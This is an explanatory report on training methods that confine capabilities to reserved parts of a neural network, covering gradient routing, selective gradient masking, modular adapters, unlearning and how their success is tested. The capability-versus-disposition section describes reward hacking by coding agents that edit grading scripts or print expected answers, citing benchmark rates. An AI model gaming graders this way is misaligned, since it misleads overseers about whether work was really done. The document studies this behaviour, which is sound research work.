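# Training methods that confine capabilities or dispositions to chosen parts of a neural network

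## What it means to confine a capability to part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinarily, every example can adjust every parameter. In localization, the developer picks some parameters before training starts and arranges the process so that a chosen skill, body of knowledge or behavioral tendency ends up mainly in them. Afterwards the developer can delete that part of the network (called ablation), switch it on for some users and off for others, or freeze it while the rest of the network continues training.

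Much of the interest comes from dual-use knowledge, which can help with both good and harmful projects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give the example of vaccine manufacture, which overlaps with the development of biological weapons. A company with only one model has to give that knowledge to all its users or to none. If the knowledge were confined to a known part of the network, a single training run could supply one version with it and one without.

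### How one example changes a network

Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each unit multiplies the input by its own weight (w₁ or w₂), and the output adds up the two results after multiplying them by v₁ and v₂:

output = v₁w₁x + v₂w₂x

Let w₁ = 0.5, v₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and v₂ = 0.5, and let the correct output for the input 2 be 3. The forward pass, which computes the output from the input, gives 1 + 1 = 2. The loss measures the error, here as half the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs, so it is 0.5. The backward pass then works back through the network from the loss to compute each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The gradients are −2 for w₁, −1 for v₁, −1 for w₂ and −2 for v₂. All are negative, so slightly raising any of the weights would lower the loss. Training moves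 each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the output rises from 2 to 2.52.

Both units contributed to the output, so training on the example changed both. If the first unit is deleted now, the second produces 1.26, up from 1 before training. A language model trains in the same way on a far larger scale. It outputs a probability for every possible next word, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that came next.

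If we repeat the step but first set the gradients of w₂ and v₂ to zero, only the first unit's weights change, and the output rises to 2.26. Deleting the first unit then brings the output back to exactly 1, as though the network had never trained on the example. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) analyzes this arrangement with matrices in place of single weights. The gradient from one memorized example updates only one block of the hidden layer, and the gradients from all other examples update only the other block.

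That only controls the example's direct effect. If the first unit keeps contributing to the output while the second trains on other data, it changes the errors on that data, and the second unit learns from those errors. The example can therefore still influence the second unit indirectly, and localization methods differ partly in how they handle this.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each token in a table of embeddings. The vectors then pass through a stack of similar blocks. Each block uses the current vectors to compute an update for every token position, then adds it to the vector at that position. The running total is called the residual stream. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in describing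 it as the network's central communication channel.

Inside each block, attention heads carry information from one token position to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a wide hidden layer, whose units are the MLP neurons, and then compresses it again. The two-unit network above is a small MLP without the nonlinear function that real ones apply between these two steps.

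Attention heads and MLP neurons are convenient places to confine a capability because a developer can reserve a few and delete them later without redesigning the rest of the network. In one small model, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in every block, as described in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Embeddings are harder to reserve because all text passes through them, so Shilov and colleagues treat them as general-purpose by default.

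Developers can also add new parts. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves a trained weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes (W + λBA)x, where λ is a scaling factor. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 16,000. Fine-tuning changes only B and A, so whatever it teaches is stored in the adapter. Because the shared weights stay fixed, developers can add or remove adapters for different tasks independently, as Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modular Deep Learning*. Roland and colleagues warn that, because adapters are small, they may lack the capacity for what a model learns in pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text.

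In a mixture of experts, a layer contains several submodules called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Designers adopted the idea because it lets a network hold many more parameters without doing more computation per token. The router usually learns its own assignments, so nobody decides in advance what each expert will hold.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is a skill or knowledge that a model has, whether or not it tends to use it. A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a particular way when it could behave in others.

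A coding agent scored by an automated grader may be able to work out that it could edit the grading script, or write a program that only prints the expected answers. Being able to do this is a capability, while a tendency to do it when the honest solution turns out to be hard is a disposition. Researchers call the behavior reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a set of prompts that helps distinguish the capability from the disposition. The most permissive prompt asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help the developers test their environments. A neutral prompt only describes the tricks, and the strictest forbids them and adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use the egregious ones. A model that hacks on request has the capability, but its behavior under the neutral prompt is better evidence of its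 disposition.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures capability more directly. Other language models read a model's reasoning and score whether it predicts what the evaluator will accept and identifies a workable exploit. Instruction tuning and training on human feedback appeared to improve a model's understanding of its evaluator, while safety behavior partly suppressed the hacking itself.

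Cheating rates do not simply follow skill either. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, shows the rate falling as capability rises among Anthropic's reasoning models. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, fourteen models made exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials, and a mid-ranked model had the highest rate, 5.3%. With so few attempts the ranking by rate is uncertain, but it does not support the idea that cheating is just a by-product of skill.

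This distinction affects what a developer should try to confine. Deleting all knowledge of how graders fail would stop the cheating, but it would also make the model bad at designing graders. Deleting the tendency to cheat would leave that knowledge in place, if the two turn out to be separable.

### Choosing the place in advance or searching for it afterwards

An alternative is to train the network normally and then look for the parameters that hold the unwanted knowledge. In *Capability Localization* (ICLR 2025), Huang, Liu and colleagues tested three such search techniques on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took 1,000 facts and had GPT-4o write four rewordings of each. If a technique finds where a model stores a fact, it should point to roughly the same place for "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is".

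| What the technique looks for | How it searches | Overlap between rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | Raises each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the correct answer | 37.3% |
| Whole layers | Corrupts the subject of the sentence, then restores internal states to find which ones bring the answer back | 32.7% |
| Chains of connected components | Discards connections that matter little and keeps the rest | 7.2% |

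Checks on the parameters themselves went no better. Doubling the activations of the neurons found by the first technique raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for randomly chosen neurons. Setting activations to zero lowered the probability more often for random neurons (82.6% of cases) than for the located ones (72.4%). Editing other layers changed facts about as well as editing the supposedly responsible one. The chains gave the right answer as the top prediction only 12.3% of the time.

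Huang and colleagues conclude that individual knowledge cannot be localized, but their tests show only that three existing techniques failed to find it in one model. They also argue that whole capabilities can be located, because in Llama2-7B the neurons picked out with one half of a dataset of math problems overlapped 96.42% with those picked out with the other half. However, averaging over hundreds of problems would make almost any measure consistent, and the neurons were hardly specific to math, since erasing them cut accuracy on a set of film reviews by 37 points. Erasing them could not show any loss in math because the model already scored zero on those problems.

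In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose where particular knowledge would be stored. They continued the pretraining of two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's text update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Because they knew the true locations, they could grade methods meant to remove knowledge. They ranked the weights by how a method changed them, then scored the method by the probability that a weight storing the targeted details ranked above one that did not, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, and a simple method given the true locations scored 0.915.

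The best existing method suppressed the addresses in the model's answers about as well, so output tests alone had not exposed the problem. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other personal data, the method given the true locations leaked the fewest email addresses, but the two methods did equally well on numerical details such as phone numbers. Randomly scattered weights may be harder to find than the places where knowledge settles naturally, so the near-chance scores probably make searching look somewhat worse than it is. Even so, the two papers together are decent evidence for choosing the location in advance.

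### Data filtering and unlearning

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is data filtering. The developer removes the forget data, the material that should not influence the model, and trains on the remaining retain data. The model then has no suppressed copy of the material for an attacker to recover. Cloud and colleagues and Roland and colleagues therefore treat filtering as the gold standard and ask how closely their methods approach it.

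Filtering training data requires good labels and a separate training run for each version of a model. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Some knowledge can't be sorted at all, because ordinary biology texts teach much of what a weapons program would need.

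Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a capability. According to Boglioni and colleagues, it should remove the unwanted answers even when questions are rephrased, leave everything else unchanged, and take less compute than retraining. A common method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as fine-tuning that pushes the model's internal vectors for the data to be forgotten toward a fixed noise vector, while keeping the vectors for other text close to their original values.

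After unlearning, a short round of fine-tuning on forget data, known as a relearning test, often brings the capability back. Part of the difficulty may lie in the model rather than the algorithm. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed. Under all three algorithms, models with less overlap between wanted and unwanted knowledge lost less of the wanted knowledge. Unlearning is the natural second comparison for localization because a developer can still use it after an ordinary training run. A localization method that did no better than unlearning would not be worth the change to pretraining.

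### Earlier modular networks

Researchers gave parts of networks separate jobs long before anyone wanted to delete those parts. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues described mixtures of experts, in which the network learns how to weight several subnetworks. A year later Hampshire and Waibel trained separate experts for subtasks they had specified beforehand, and were possibly among the first to do so, according to Pfeiffer and colleagues. Later designs assigned modules by language or language family in translation, by text or image in models that handle both, and by robot and task in robotics. The usual aims were to stop tasks from interfering with one another and to reuse skills in new combinations. In work closer to the subject of this report, Gururangan and colleagues gave each domain of text its own expert in every layer. By disabling an expert, they could approximate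 a model that had not trained on that domain.

### The choices every method makes

A localization method must specify which parameters take part in the forward pass, which ones the backward pass may update, and which data labels determine both. These choices are separate. For example, the frozen weights under a LoRA adapter help compute the output but receive no updates.

| Training on | Active in the forward pass | Weights that change | What decides |
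|---|---|---|---|
| Any text, ordinary training | All | All | Nothing; all data get the same treatment |
| Fine-tuning data, LoRA | Frozen model and adapter | Adapter only | The developer's choice of fine-tuning data |
| Forget text, Shilov and colleagues | All | Reserved heads and neurons only | A topic label |
| Retain text, Shilov and colleagues | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved parts | A topic label |
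| Specialist text, Roland and colleagues | Shared core and the module for that field | The module always, the core some of the time | The dataset the text comes from |

If the reserved parts stayed active in the forward pass on all general text, the rest of the network could come to depend on them, and deleting them would damage ordinary skills. Shilov and colleagues therefore set the reserved parts to zero on text they are confident is harmless. Occasionally letting specialist text update the core improves performance in that field, but it also stores some of the knowledge in the core, where it remains after the reserved parts are deleted.

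Labels can be as coarse as the name of a dataset or as fine as a single word. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", as labels. In another, where an agent moved around a grid, they used the kind of square where the agent ended up. Every method also needs a rule for unlabeled data. Shilov and colleagues let unlabeled text train the whole network as usual.

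## How researchers test whether confinement worked

The most direct check is an ablation test. The developer measures the loss on forget data and on retain data, deletes the reserved part of the network, and measures both again. If that part held the forget knowledge and little else, the forget loss rises sharply and the retain loss barely changes.

The loss before deletion matters too, because a model that never learned the forget material will do badly on it whatever the developer deletes. Shilov and colleagues used selective gradient masking (SGTM) to try to confine biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. In their main experiment, the model's biology loss before deletion matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 15% of the compute. Much of the high loss after deletion therefore reflects biology that the model had never learned well.

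### Damage that looks like forgetting

A high forget loss can also mean that the deletion damaged the whole model. Cloud and colleagues saw this in the 0.7-billion-parameter model for which they used 20 biology tokens as labels. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss on text about hazardous biology by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text, and fine-tuned it for another 20 steps on two biology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original value, and the web-text loss was 0.03 above. The evidence for localization is the gap between these two figures, which is far smaller than the initial increases.

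Controls help separate the two effects. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues added the same extra neurons without routing anything to them, then deleted them. The loss hardly changed, so deletion alone did not explain the forgetting in the routed model. Shilov and colleagues instead plot forget loss against retain loss at checkpoints throughout training. If the confined model has a higher forget loss than a filtered model at the same retain loss, general weakness probably does not explain the difference.

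### A few bad tokens or a whole subject

The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate an average. Suppose a model gives nine tokens a probability of 0.5 each (a loss of 0.69) and a tenth token about two in a billion (a loss of 20). The mean loss is 2.62. A model that gives all ten tokens a probability of 0.073 has the same mean loss, although it predicts nine of them much worse.

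Cloud and colleagues had routed particular words, so they worried that deleting the reserved neurons would suppress those words but leave the model's knowledge of biology intact. This could happen if training pushed the original neurons to make the words less likely while the reserved neurons made them more likely. They recomputed the biology loss without the 20 routed tokens, and the increase after repair and retraining was 0.17, compared with 0.18 when those tokens were included.

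Shilov and colleagues calibrate the loss to correct for extreme values. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. After ablation, some of these scores can be so low that the model does worse than guessing at random, which for their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. They therefore train a logit bias, a number for each token that they add to its score. The training minimizes the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss, so the bias lowers the forget loss only where this barely raises the retain loss. They apply the same correction to filtered models, fitting the bias on forget data those models never trained on.

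The bias is the same in every context, so it can restore how often the model predicts a word like "enzyme", but it can't help the model predict where the word will appear. Loss that remains after calibration is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than loss measured before it. However, calibration also wouldn't remove suppression that depends on the context.

Researchers can also check the distribution of losses over individual tokens. After calibration, the biology losses in the SGTM model had shifted toward moderately higher values, without a long tail of extreme ones. Roland and colleagues shaded the tokens of sample sentences by how much ablation raised their loss. In a sentence about dormant herpes infection, words such as "latency" and "viral" became harder to predict while grammatical words hardly changed, as expected if the model lost knowledge of the subject but kept its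 general language ability.

The same pattern appeared under MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the data it is meant to forget. Fine-tuning brings back most of what MaxEnt seems to remove, and Roland and colleagues chose the sentences to illustrate the effect. The shading is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has gone.

### Decoding what remains inside

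All these figures come from the model's outputs. To examine an internal representation directly, Cloud and colleagues trained certificate decoders. They started with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Gradient routing sent what the network learned from digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and what it learned from 5–9 to the bottom 16.

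A certificate decoder is a separate network that receives only one half of the code and learns to redraw all ten digits from it. Training it does not change the code. If the main decoder can redraw a 3 from the full code but the certificate decoder cannot redraw one from the bottom half, the bottom half probably lacks the information needed to draw a 3.

The table gives the certificate's average error per pixel when it used the bottom half. The penalties are two extra loss terms, one that pushes the numbers in the code toward zero and one that discourages correlation between the halves.

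| How the autoencoder trained | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| All digits, gradient routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| All digits, gradient routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no routing, penalty toward zero | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The first row shows the intended result. In the second, the certificate did equally badly on 0–4 but also failed on the digits that were meant to be retained. Someone who checked only the forget digits would have judged both runs successful.

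The autoencoder in the third row had never trained on 0–4, yet the certificate redrew those digits well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Successful decoding therefore doesn't prove that forget data influenced the code. Failed decoding isn't conclusive either, since a larger decoder might have succeeded.

Comparing an unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget data is a better test than requiring that nothing about that data can be decoded. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrain several models without the forget data, which also shows how much internal representations vary by chance. Many unlearned models that looked successful from their outputs had representations that differed from those of the retrained models by more than this variation.

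In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) tried to recover information that image classifiers had been trained to unlearn. Jang identified features specific to a class of images and used them to steer the model's activations, without changing any weights. This recovered the information at a high rate for most of the 12 unlearning methods tested. These studies concern unlearning, but a developer could apply the same checks to a model after ablation.

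### Relearning tests

A relearning test measures how quickly the forget loss falls during fine-tuning. If the knowledge is still in the weights but blocked, a small change can remove the block, and performance returns after a few examples. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to learn it again, about as slowly as a model that never had it. A filtered model should therefore go through the same test, because it is hard to say what counts as fast without that comparison.

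Testing a model by fine-tuning it on forget data also teaches it that data. To reduce this problem, *Erase or Hide?* (2025) unlearns a set of facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tunes the model on 10% or 30% of them, and tests it on the rest. When the facts left out of fine-tuning also return, the model is very unlikely to have learned them from the fine-tuning examples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data that does not overlap with the targeted content can also bring that content back in unlearned models.

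The format of the data can change the test result. In one experiment in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), relearning nearly restored the original accuracy when the model had to pick the letter of an answer, but helped little when it had to write the answer out. The paper also argues that an efficient attack may depend on knowing which unlearning algorithm the developer used, so a model can pass because the tester picked the wrong attack. A model can also fail because the fine-tuning taught it the answers.

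The test's main weakness is how little data and compute it uses. To test gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), Roland and colleagues fine-tune on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each forget field, or about 0.5 million tokens per field. They go over this sample up to 200 times and record the lowest loss on separate validation text. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that someone with much more data or compute could partly restore the capability, even in a model trained on filtered data.

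The sample size also stays fixed while the models and their training data grow. The sample equals roughly 22% of the training text in one forget field for the smallest model, with 50 million parameters, but only about 0.2% for the largest, with 5 billion. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement in resistance at larger scale must come from the relatively weaker attack.

Shilov and colleagues fine-tune every parameter on an equal mix of forget and retain text, without fixing the sample size, and count the steps until the forget loss matches that of a model trained without filtering. Each step uses 260,000 forget tokens, so two steps use about as much distinct forget text as the whole GRAM sample. A curve of forget loss over these steps is more informative than a single figure because it can show a fast early recovery followed by slow learning, which would suggest that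 the method had hidden some of the knowledge and removed the rest.

General damage can also distort this test, because a weaker model may learn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general-knowledge loss matched that of the SGTM model.

### Turning loss into compute

Loss figures are hard to compare because each further reduction takes more training. Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each dataset about 100 times during training, and fit a curve L(s) giving the loss after s steps. Running the curve backwards, written L⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline had a particular loss. The ratio is:

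compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline's loss at step s is L(s) = 2 + (s/1000)^(−0.5) and it trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 2 + 10^(−0.5), or about 2.316. If another model has a loss of 2.447, subtracting 2 gives 0.447, which is about 5^(−0.5). The baseline had that loss at step 5,000, so the other model's compute ratio is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5. The two losses differ by only 0.131, but the baseline needed half its training run to lower its loss by that amount. Early in training, the same reduction, from 3.131 to 3, would take only about 218 steps.

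The constant 2 makes this arithmetic easy, but in practice a model with a loss of 1.9 would match no step. Roland and colleagues therefore fit L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), which falls toward zero as s grows. Any positive loss then has a matching step, and a model that beats the baseline scores above 1. Such scores rely on extending the curve past the end of the baseline's run.

Ideally, a model would score at least 1 on everything it should keep and 0 on everything it should lose. Even filtered models don't get near 0 when forget and retain text have a lot in common. On children's stories divided by topic, filtered models scored 0.78 on topics left out of their training data, because most of what makes a story predictable is unrelated to its topic. GRAM scored 0.77 on the same topics, which is about as good as filtering.

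A lower score on forget topics can mean that the model learned little overall, rather than better confinement. In the same experiment, the design with a separate expert for each domain and no shared core scored 0.26 on forget topics, but it also scored 0.25 on the general stories.

Shilov and colleagues report a similar figure as a compute penalty, so a 5% penalty corresponds to a ratio of 0.95. They fit their curve to the final losses of four models of different sizes instead of checkpoints from one run, so numbers from the two papers are not strictly interchangeable.

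### Leakage

Leakage measures how much a model learned outside the reserved part from forget data that nobody had labeled. Shilov and colleagues define it by finding an ordinary model that does equally well on the forget data:

leakage = forget tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same forget loss / unlabeled forget tokens in the confined model's training data

The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After training and ablation, they measured the model's loss on Spanish. They also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and interpolated to find that about 965,000 Spanish tokens gave the same loss. Leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Data filtering has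 100% leakage by definition, because every forget token that the filter misses trains the model normally.

This leakage figure has the same weaknesses as the forget loss. Shilov and colleagues did not calibrate the losses here, to keep comparisons between model sizes simple. If ablation left some Spanish words with extremely low probabilities, the loss would be too high, the matching number of tokens too low, and the leakage would be underestimated. Two models with the same loss on Spanish may also have learned different things about it. And a small percentage can still represent a lot of text. The 965,000 tokens here are nearly twice the sample Roland and colleagues use to restore a capability.

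### What loss leaves out

Loss measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, such as an encyclopedia article, but misuse involves practical tasks. Roland and colleagues point out that loss is a good guide to performance on practical tasks in ordinary models, though it may not give a complete picture. There is less reason to trust this relationship after researchers delete part of the network. A dangerous procedure might also depend on a few details that barely affect the average loss over millions of tokens.

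Testing for dangerous capabilities would be more direct than measuring loss. Shilov and colleagues did not use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, because their models, with at most 254 million parameters, were too small to give meaningful scores. They removed Spanish and encyclopedic biology as stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Roland and colleagues trained much larger models on real virology and cybersecurity papers but still judged them by loss.

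The published sample stories give a rough idea of how the model behaves. In one, a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound. The GRAM model has him meet an alien when the module for alien stories is on, and find tiny robots working in the fields when it is off. A few samples like these can show that the model writes about something else with the module off, but not whether a determined user could still get it to write about aliens.

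Finally, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology may still be able to read a virology paper and answer questions about it. Data filtering has this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it. To measure it, a tester would have to give the ablated model relevant documents and a task that depends on them.

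## Gradient routing with masked activations

Gradient routing changes only the backward pass. For each training example, the developer supplies numbers that weaken, block or reverse the gradients as they travel back through chosen parts of the network. Cloud and colleagues published the method in October 2024 and revised the paper that November. Selective gradient masking began as an attempt to improve on it.

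### The routed derivative

Any neural network can be drawn as a graph. Each node computes something, such as the activation of one neuron, and an edge runs from node v to node u if u uses v's output. The nodes that use v's output directly are the children of v, and the last node is the loss L. Ordinary backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss at v by adding up one term for each child u: how much the loss changes with u, times how much u changes with v. Gradient routing puts one more factor into each term:

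D(v) = Σ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v, summed over the children u of v

Here D(v) is the routed derivative at v, and α(v,u) is the weight the developer gives the edge between v and u for the current example. The calculation starts at the loss with D(L) = 1 and works backwards. If every α is 1, the result is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient through an edge, and an α of 0.5 halves it. A negative α flips the gradient's sign, so the update through that edge pushes the loss up instead of down. Any standard optimizer can then use the routed derivatives.

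Because D(u) appears in the formula for D(v), an edge weight also affects the gradients of everything before it. If a parameter in an early layer affects the loss only through a blocked edge, it gets no gradient from that example. In a transformer, though, gradients can usually bypass a masked layer through the residual stream, because each block adds its update to the stream. A forget token can therefore still change the embeddings and the earlier blocks.

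Storing a separate α for every edge and every example would take far too much memory, so Cloud and colleagues mask only a few places, such as the outputs of certain neurons. They give the same mask to a whole group of examples or to every occurrence of a token. The masking adds negligible computation compared with the network's matrix multiplications.

### One line of code

In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the method takes one extra line after a layer has computed its activations, `act`:

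`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

The mask holds one number for each activation, and the asterisks multiply entry by entry. `act.detach()` has the same values as `act`, but the backward pass treats it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. The coefficients `mask` and `1 - mask` add up to 1, so x equals `act` whatever the mask contains, and the line doesn't change the forward pass. In the backward pass, only `mask * act` contributes, and it multiplies the gradient by the mask, which is the α in the formula. With a mask of −0.75, the line computes −0.75 × act + 1.75 × act, which is still `act`, but the gradient changes sign and its magnitude shrinks by a quarter.

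In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, the weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1 lead into the neurons, and v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.5 lead out of them. Suppose the input 2 stands for a forget token and the correct output is 3. The developer has reserved the second neuron for forget data, so the mask for this token is (0, 1).

The activations are 1 and 2. For the first neuron the line computes 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1, and for the second 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2. The output is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, as it would be without a mask. The gradients differ:

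| Gradient for | Ordinary training | With mask (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, into the first neuron | −2 | 0 |
| w₂, into the second neuron | −1 | −1 |
| v₁, out of the first neuron | −1 | −1 |
| v₂, out of the second neuron | −2 | −2 |
| The input, from any earlier layer | −1 | −0.5 |

Of the incoming weights, only w₂ changes. The outgoing weight v₁ also changes, although it belongs to the neuron that the mask was meant to protect, because its gradient is the first neuron's activation times the output error, and both lie downstream of the mask. With a step size of 0.05, the output rises to 2.31. If the developer then deletes the second neuron, the first produces 1.05, compared with 1 before training and 1.26 after ordinary training, so the mask stopped most but not all of the learning in the first neuron. When the gradients of both of the protected neuron's weights were zero, deletion returned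 the output to exactly its old value. The last row shows that, through the recursion, an earlier layer still learns from the forget token, but with half the usual signal, because the mask closes one of the two paths back to it.

### Splitting an autoencoder by digit

The simplest demonstration uses the autoencoder with the 32-number code, trained on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to the code. For digits 0–4, the mask is sixteen ones followed by sixteen zeros, and for 5–9 it is the reverse. As before, they test whether a certificate decoder can redraw digits 0–4 from the bottom half of the code.

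Routing alone did not achieve the split. The training loss also needed an L1 penalty of 0.003 times the sum of the absolute values of the 32 numbers. A penalty on correlations between the two halves helped too, but less. The table shows the certificate's average error per pixel when it reconstructs images from the bottom half. In the two runs with routing, each group of digits had its own main decoder.

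| Training | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing and penalties | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The explanation is probably that the masks block the gradient of the reconstruction error but not the gradient of the penalties. When the network trains on a 3, the bottom half of the code gets no reconstruction gradient, and the penalties push its values toward zero. When it trains on a 7, the reconstruction gradient counteracts the penalties and preserves the useful values. Over many images, the bottom half learns to stay near zero for digits 0–4. Without the penalty, nothing pushes it toward zero on those digits, and the features it learned from 5–9 describe them well enough to reconstruct them.

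Removing only the correlation penalty weakened the split (0.28 against 0.11) but did not eliminate it. Cloud and colleagues also tried a harder version in which all ten digits could train the bottom half and only 5–9 were kept from training the top half. This required raising the L1 penalty on the bottom half to 0.02, and gave errors of 0.23 on 0–4 and 0.13 on 5–9. They were also able to divide the code into ten parts, one per digit. An image classifier with 100 categories showed a similar separation, but its accuracy fell significantly.

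The autoencoder results were visibly less clean in settings other than those in the main experiment. The researchers call the separation of digits "unnatural" for a network that would otherwise share features among them, which seems fair. This makes MNIST a hard test of the method but also an unrepresentative one, because the knowledge that developers want to remove from a language model may overlap less with the rest of its knowledge, or may overlap more, as with virology and ordinary cell biology.

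### One dimension for California

The next experiment used a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers, trained on about 5.9 billion tokens of educational web text. The label was a single token, "California" with a space in front. Wherever that was the next token to predict, Cloud and colleagues set the gradients to zero on all but one dimension of the residual stream at the outputs of layers 6 to 18. In these layers, whatever the model learned from those positions had to go into the weights that write to that one dimension.

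To see what the dimension represented, they ranked tokens by how closely their vectors in the unembedding matrix lined up with it. This matrix holds a vector for every token and turns the model's final internal vector into a score for each. Variants of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. The rest of the top 300 included Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and "almonds", along with some apparent noise, such as "villain" and "timeout". None of the words other than "California" had a mask of its own.

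The researchers take this as evidence that routing a narrow label localizes a broader concept. The list is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because language models tend to give related words similar vectors anyway. A dimension that lines up with "California" would probably also line up somewhat with "Oregon" even if the routing had affected only the word "California". The experiment does show that a developer can choose in advance which dimension will carry a concept. The usual way to find such a direction is to search a trained model for it, and the result is normally a combination of all the dimensions.

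Adding −30 to the dimension after layer 10 also steered the model's writing toward California. The added value was negative because the concept happened to settle on the negative side of the dimension. Of five steered samples, three discuss the state at length, one lists it among others in a passage about education funding, and one is about the nervous system and never mentions it. The steering made the text less coherent. One sample begins, "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida."

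### Expand, Route, Ablate

Steering changes what a model writes about but does not remove what it has learned. To remove that knowledge, Cloud and colleagues developed Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They tested it most thoroughly on an eight-layer, 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 short children's stories written by a language model. They wanted the model to lose what it learned from the forget set, which was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, and still write the other stories well.

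**Expand.** The researchers added 64 randomly initialized MLP neurons to each of the first five layers. They chose MLP neurons because earlier research suggested that transformers store facts there. When they tried attention heads instead, deleting the reserved parts did more harm to performance on the retain stories.

The **route** step trains the model on all the stories. On retain stories, every gradient flows normally. On forget stories, each token has its own mask, which keeps the gradient weight at 1 for the new neurons and lowers it for the original ones. The reduction depends on how much more often the token occurs in forget stories than in retain stories. "Tree" occurs only in forget stories, so its weight on the original neurons is −0.75. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, so its weight is about 0.27. "Room" and "fish" keep a weight of 1.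 All neurons take part in the forward pass.

**Ablate.** Delete the 320 new neurons, then fine-tune on 64 retain stories to repair the damage. Two steps or fewer were usually enough.

With the negative weight of −0.75, each "tree" token trains the new neurons to predict it and pushes the weights leading into the original neurons away from predicting it. Cloud and colleagues call this a possible "internal tug of war", which made them worry that deletion might only suppress certain words. In a preliminary check, they compared ERA with a model that had never trained on the forget stories. ERA had higher loss on the forget tokens they had not routed and lower loss on the routed ones. If ERA had only suppressed the routed words, we would expect the opposite.

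### Comparison with filtering and RMU

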